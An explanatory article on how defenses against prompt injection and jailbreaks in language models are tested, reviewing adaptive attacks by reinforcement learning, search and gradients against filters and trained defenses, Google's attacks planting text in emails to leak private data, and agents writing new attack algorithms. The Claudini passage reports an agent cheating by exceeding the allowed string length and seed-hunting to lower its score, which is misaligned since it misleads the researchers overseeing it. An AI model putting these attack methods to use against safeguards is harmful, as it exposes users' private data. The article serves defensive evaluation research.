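Three of the twelve defenses add something to the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a protective passage optimized against known attacks. Three others (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model on attacks prepared in advance. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate filter models that screen text for attacks. DataSentinel and MELON, the two detectors discussed earlier, rely on information that the attacker supposedly lacks.

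Nasr and colleagues used four attack methods: gradient-based attacks such as GCG, the reinforcement learning that beat DataSentinel, the language-model-guided search that beat MELON, and attacks that people wrote and revised by hand.

The attackers' access ranged from seeing the model's weights to seeing only its replies. The search used against the filters also received the filter's verdict and confidence score, which an outsider might not see.

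Reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, and a gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning also succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and in every case tested against StruQ. Search succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, which had reported a 2% success rate for static attacks. The table shows results on the AgentDojo tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, and the last column gives the search's success rate with GPT-5 Mini instead. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario.

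| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack | Search | Median queries to succeed | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
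| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

The static attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense. A test of any defense with that attack on that model would have shown a perfect result, even if the defense did nothing.

The last column also shows that success rates above 90% depend partly on the model. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise the figures for GPT-5 Mini. On that model, Spotlighting cut the search's success from 75% to 47%, although they write that the prompting defenses add no robustness. With 80 scenarios, the difference is too large to attribute to chance, but a longer search might remove it.

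More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The gap between 100% and 69% therefore comes mainly from comparing the combined results of many people with a single run of the search.

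The success rate of human submissions is a poor measure of a defense. With PromptGuard, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it. A filter is unlikely to help attackers, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how often they submitted.

Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank defenses, because they kept each defense's original benchmark and chose a different attack for each. They also checked all reported attacks by hand, because automated scoring made mistakes. Against StruQ, for example, the attacker model learned to earn high scores by repeating a phrase many times, which shows little about the defense.

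They also left out defenses such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, an injection can't change such a plan, so the attack would be certain to fail. The twelve failures therefore provide little evidence about defenses that take the decision away from the model, though these designs handle fewer kinds of task.

### Google's tests of Gemini

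Google had published its own adaptive tests five months earlier, in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. The attacker plants text in an email or a calendar event and wants Gemini to send out private data, such as the user's passport number. The attacker doesn't know the number or the earlier conversation, so the text has to work in many different conversations. The search therefore looks for the text x that maximizes

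(1/N) Σᵢ success( conversation i, private data i, x )

This is expectation over transformation (EOT) with conversations in place of rotations. Google's researchers drew a new batch of 25 to 50 invented conversations at each step, for the same reason Athalye and Sutskever drew new zooms, and measured success on 500 conversations not used in the search. In every setting, at least one attack succeeded more than 70% of the time against an undefended Gemini 2.0. Finding a highly successful text cost less than $10.

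They then tested eight defenses with three attacks each. They included paraphrasing because they expected many injections to be fragile. In 16 of the 24 combinations, an attack optimized against the defended model did at least as well as one optimized without the defense. In the other eight, it did worse. The researchers compare this to obfuscated gradients, because the defense gave the search a poor signal without removing the attacks. An attacker can try both, so a tester should report the higher of the two success rates.

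Google trained Gemini 2.5 on large numbers of successful attacks. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table compares success rates for attacks optimized against each model.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Attacks (fluent text) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic (fluent text) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
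| Beam Search (random tokens) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The training almost eliminated attacks made of random tokens, even for the tool it had left out, but it was much less effective against fluent attacks. Perplexity filters also worked better against random tokens than against fluent text.

Before running these attacks, the researchers had tried 1,799 prompts with injections optimized against Gemini 2.0. Success fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on the new model. The researchers write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had stopped there. The 18% is not directly comparable with the table because those prompts used other tools.

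Adding a warning at the end of the prompt, telling the model not to reveal private information, greatly reduced the Tree of Attacks' success rate, to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. The warning also hinders users who want to share such information with someone they trust. Nasr and colleagues later defeated other prompt-level defenses with a stronger search, so an attacker could probably exceed 6.2%.

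### Why success is hard to define

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers took on a harder problem when they moved from image classifiers to language models. For images, a test can limit each pixel's change to 8/255, count a wrong label as a successful attack, and measure ordinary performance by accuracy on a fixed set of pictures. Language models have no agreed equivalent for any of these.

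Users can type anything, so attacks have no natural limit. Whether a reply is harmful is partly a matter of opinion, and people without expert knowledge struggle to tell whether dangerous-looking instructions would work. Researchers often leave the decision to another language model, which an attack may also fool. If the defense contains a similar judge, the defense and the test will make the same mistakes, as may have happened in SmoothLLM's PAIR experiment. Ordinary performance is hard to measure because it covers everything people use a chatbot for. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so nobody can be sure of repeating a result.

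Rando and colleagues also consider the view that jailbreaks are the simpler problem, because a language model only has to avoid certain behavior in every context, while a classifier must be able to give each label when it is correct. Erase-and-check relies on this asymmetry for its guarantee, which covers only a narrow set of attacks.

Whether an attack counts as a success can depend on how "jailbreak" is defined. In June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's model Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic later published an early draft of a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

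Prompt injections against agents are easier to score, because software can check whether the agent made the forbidden tool call. Rando and colleagues recommend studying well-defined problems like this for scientific understanding, and accepting vaguer ones when the aim is to expose a real danger.

### How governments and developers test safeguards

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different requests. In December 2025, the government announced that this time had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, but that every system tested was still vulnerable. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team (people who attack a system to test it), reported in a talk that month that the time for some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours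 within six months (Davies, 2025, *State of Jailbreaks*). Jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were hardly more resistant, which suggests that the gains came from work on safeguards.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Hours of expert time are easy to understand, but they depend on who the experts are and what tools they have. They also measure only the time to the first success, after which an attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak.

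Human testing isn't enough either, as the history of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers shows. According to AISI, people had spent more than 3,700 hours attacking this safeguard and found only one fully successful attack. In February 2026, AISI announced the automated attack by Davies and colleagues. People had outdone the automated search in Nasr and colleagues' competition, but here automation found what people had mostly missed.

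Developers now publish some adaptive results. One Anthropic model report has separate sections on outside red-teamers, adaptive attackers against different kinds of agent, and a live bug bounty, which pays people for successful attacks. In its May 2026 report on Opus 4.8, Anthropic said the model was somewhat easier to divert with prompt injections than the previous one, but that added safeguards closed the gap. Other companies have disclosed less. VentureBeat found in early 2026 that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 included benchmark scores but did not show how attackers' success grew with repeated attempts, and that Google's report on Gemini 3 gave only improvements relative to earlier models.

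Prompt injections can succeed far more often when attackers make repeated attempts. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, strong prompt injections succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time in one attempt, 33.6% in ten and 63% in a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the success rate would be 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The real figures are lower, presumably because some targets are much harder than others. Publishing only the single-attempt rate would therefore have understated the risk from repeated attempts, while extrapolating from it would have overstated that risk.

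Static attacks are now a poor test of the strongest models. In a June study, the Italian research institute AI4I (2026) attacked Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Static attacks such as encodings, ciphers and role-play succeeded in at most 0.2% of roughly 50,000 attempts on each model. Almost all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks in which a language model rewrote its prompt after each refusal, usually within one or two rewrites.

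### AI agents as adaptive attackers

Designing an attack for each defense takes skilled work, which is one reason so many papers skip it. AI agents can now do part of this work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the paper and code for an image defense and asked for images that would defeat it. The benchmark contains 51 implementations from real research code and 24 rewritten as exercises. In March 2025, the best agent on the research implementations broke 21% of them. Another agent broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the research implementations. In the version published later that year, several agents together broke 37% of the research implementations and 87% of the exercises. The agents in these tests are now well over a year old, so current ones can probably do better.

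Coding agents have already written attacks on language models that outperform the best published search methods. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a library of more than 30 attack algorithms and a fixed computing budget per attack, and let them repeatedly write and test new algorithms. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, OpenAI's open model for labeling messages as safe or unsafe. The agents developed their algorithms on a single harmful request. On 40 new requests, the best algorithms from two separate runs had success rates of 75% and 80%, compared with 48% for the best existing method.

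The agents also developed algorithms by trying to force three unrelated models to output random tokens. The best of these algorithms succeeded in all 50 tests against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, while the best existing method, after automatic tuning, succeeded in 82%. A designer who had tested MetaSecAlign with the existing method would have thought the model more robust than it was, because the method's search was weak.

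Most of the progress came from combining known methods and tuning their settings. The agents did much worse without the library. They also cheated. After running out of real improvements, one agent made the attack string longer than allowed and searched for random seeds that happened to score well. This lowered the reported loss but did not help on new requests, so the researchers needed tests that the agent had never seen.

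Panfilov and colleagues argue that any new defense should have to withstand attacks that agents develop in this way. That is a reasonable minimum for defenses whose weights the tester has, but it covers only part of an adaptive attack. The agents built better general search methods, but they did not study how MetaSecAlign works to find a way around it, as Nasr and colleagues did with MELON. The agents' methods also need gradients, which outsiders don't have for commercial models.

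*AutoDojo* (2026) introduces an attack tool that needs no gradients and only a small number of queries. It uses a language model to rewrite a prompt injection to suit each defense. Of ten defenses tested, five kept a static attack's success rate close to zero on an agent using GPT-4o-mini. Rewriting the attack raised its success rate against four of those five. The exception was Progent, which checks the agent's tool calls against fixed rules. Attacks were also much more successful when the user's request left details open, as ordinary requests often do.

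Progent's result is encouraging, but a low-effort attack can't show whether rule-based monitors would withstand a strong attacker who knows the rules. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) treats that question as open.

Tools that take few resources to run also make it easy to run an adaptive test that is too short. *APEX* (2026), a paper on a newer defense for agents, uses a version of AutoDojo that tries one new injection per round for at most four rounds. In the table from Nasr and colleagues, successful searches took a median of 13 queries even against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models and attacks differ, but surviving four attempts is weak evidence of robustness in either setting.

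### A procedure for defenses that rely on fragility

A test should begin with the claim that the defense needs to be true. Let σ(x, k) be the survival rate of attack x after a random change of size k, and let A be the set of all attacks that the threat model permits. The defense needs

σ(x, k) ≤ s for every x in A

where s is low enough for the defense to work. With a majority vote, s has to be below one half. Most papers instead report the average of σ over attacks from a search that ignored σ. Writing down A also exposes hidden limits. If users can type prompts of any length, A has to include very short attack strings and very long ones.

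The tester can then plot attack survival and ordinary performance against k on the same chart. The chart should show survival for individual attacks as well as the average, with a second set of curves for attacks optimized to survive alteration. Testing one attack on 100 altered copies gives its survival rate with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. If the curves for optimized attacks stay high at every k that ordinary users can tolerate, the defense has no workable setting.

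To find such attacks, the tester has to search against the complete system, including any filter, vote or rewriting step, and average over its random choices. This takes many draws. If one candidate attack survives 20% of the random changes and another survives 30%, a tester using ten draws for each will prefer the worse one about 30% of the time. With 100 draws each, that falls to about 5%. The best-scoring of many candidates will also tend to have had lucky draws, so the tester should measure the final attack again with new ones.

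A vote can hide progress from the search, much as rounding hides it from gradient descent. If an attack's survival rate rises from 5% to 30%, its chance of winning a vote over ten copies rises only from almost zero to 4.7%, so a search scored on the vote would get almost no signal for most of that improvement. The tester should score each candidate by its survival rate on single copies and use the vote only for the final measurement.

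Some results suggest that the attack is too weak. These include the warning signs for obfuscated gradients, which apply here too, and an adaptive attack doing worse than a static one. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) reports that a defense against malicious tool descriptions stopped every reworded attack. But the rewording also lowered the attacks' success against the baseline. Making the attacks look innocent had apparently weakened them, which partly explains why none succeeded against the defense. The paper's tests with two automated search methods are better evidence for the defense, because those methods strengthened the attacks and still rarely succeeded.

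The tester should keep raising the attack budget until the success rate levels off, and publish the whole curve of success against budget. The plateau may still reflect the limits of the search rather than the strength of the defense. The search by Nasr and colleagues usually leveled off after 100 to 200 queries, yet people succeeded in scenarios where it had failed. Restarting from different points or switching to another method helps show whether the search or the defense caused the plateau. The test also needs enough requests, because an attack that fails on all of 50 could still have a true success rate of almost 6%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 failures with no successes.

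Testers should report the attack success rate both per attempt and over many attempts. As the figures for Opus 4.5 show, they should measure the rate over many attempts directly instead of calculating it from the per-attempt rate.

The same report needs to cover how much the defense disrupts ordinary use. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found that most published evaluations leave out false positive rates, and gives the example of a defense that stops 95% of attacks but flags 40% of legitimate behavior. For agents, the protocol in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* also counts how often the system asks the user for approval. Frequent requests annoy users and give an attacker more chances to get their consent.

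Finally, people should attack the system with full knowledge of how it works. Participants in the competition run by Nasr and colleagues did not know whether they faced a defense or which one it was, so their success, if anything, understates what informed attackers could achieve. Nasr and colleagues suggest that designers spend time trying to break their own defense by hand and publish it in a form that others can easily attack.

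### SmoothLLM's original evaluation

Robey and colleagues did more than most designers by stating their assumption numerically, trying an adaptive attack and measuring ordinary performance. The table compares their evaluation of SmoothLLM with this procedure.

| Part of the test | What the original evaluation has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about all permitted attacks | A proof for k-unstable suffixes | Evidence that attackers can't find other suffixes |
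| Survival against size of change | Average success of standard GCG suffixes | Curves for individual suffixes and for suffixes optimized to survive |
| Attack on the whole system | Suffixes optimized against a token-replacing substitute | A search that averages over the real character changes |
| Budget | A fair estimate of GCG's cost | Success of a real adaptive attack as its budget rises |
| Repeated attempts | Success in a single attempt | Success over many attempts with new random changes |
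| Ordinary use | Three question-answering tests and an instruction-following test | More tests on which the undefended model is well above chance |
| Human testers | None | Attacks by people who know the defense |

The most important missing test is a search over real character changes, which would not have required very much more computation. Testing every one of GCG's 256,000 candidates on 20 altered copies would take about 5.1 million evaluations. But if the tester first ranked each step's 512 candidates on the unaltered prompt, then averaged over 20 random changes for only the best 16, each step would take 832 evaluations, about 1.6 times as many as ordinary GCG.

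Nobody can say in advance whether that search would have found suffixes that survive typos. If it had failed even after several restarts and with a rising budget, that would have been real evidence that GCG suffixes are hard to make robust to typos, though it would not have tested fluent attacks such as PAIR.

### What static tests and partial defenses are good for

A fixed set of old attacks takes little effort to run and gives comparable results each time, so developers can run it on every new version of a model. A sudden rise in the attacks' success rate means something has gone wrong, and if an old attack already beats a new defense, developers don't need to develop an adaptive one. Google's 1,799 reused prompts showed that the training had changed the model's behavior, but it would have been a mistake to treat the 18% as an estimate of what a new attacker could achieve. Static tests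 also lose value as developers train on the same attacks or very similar ones.

Partial defenses can stop people who copy attacks from the internet, and most people who try to misuse a chatbot probably won't spend hours on it. Nasr and colleagues, who broke every filter they tested, still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) found that simple safeguards on small open models reduced straightforward attacks but consistently failed against long prompts that build up an argument.

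Whether a partial defense is worth having depends on how much it interferes with ordinary tasks. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard cut the static attack's success rate from 30% to zero and the search's from 100% to 71%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. With MELON, the static attack also never succeeded and the agent completed 58% of ordinary tasks, but the search succeeded 89% of the time. A company worried mainly about copied attacks would therefore do better with MELON.
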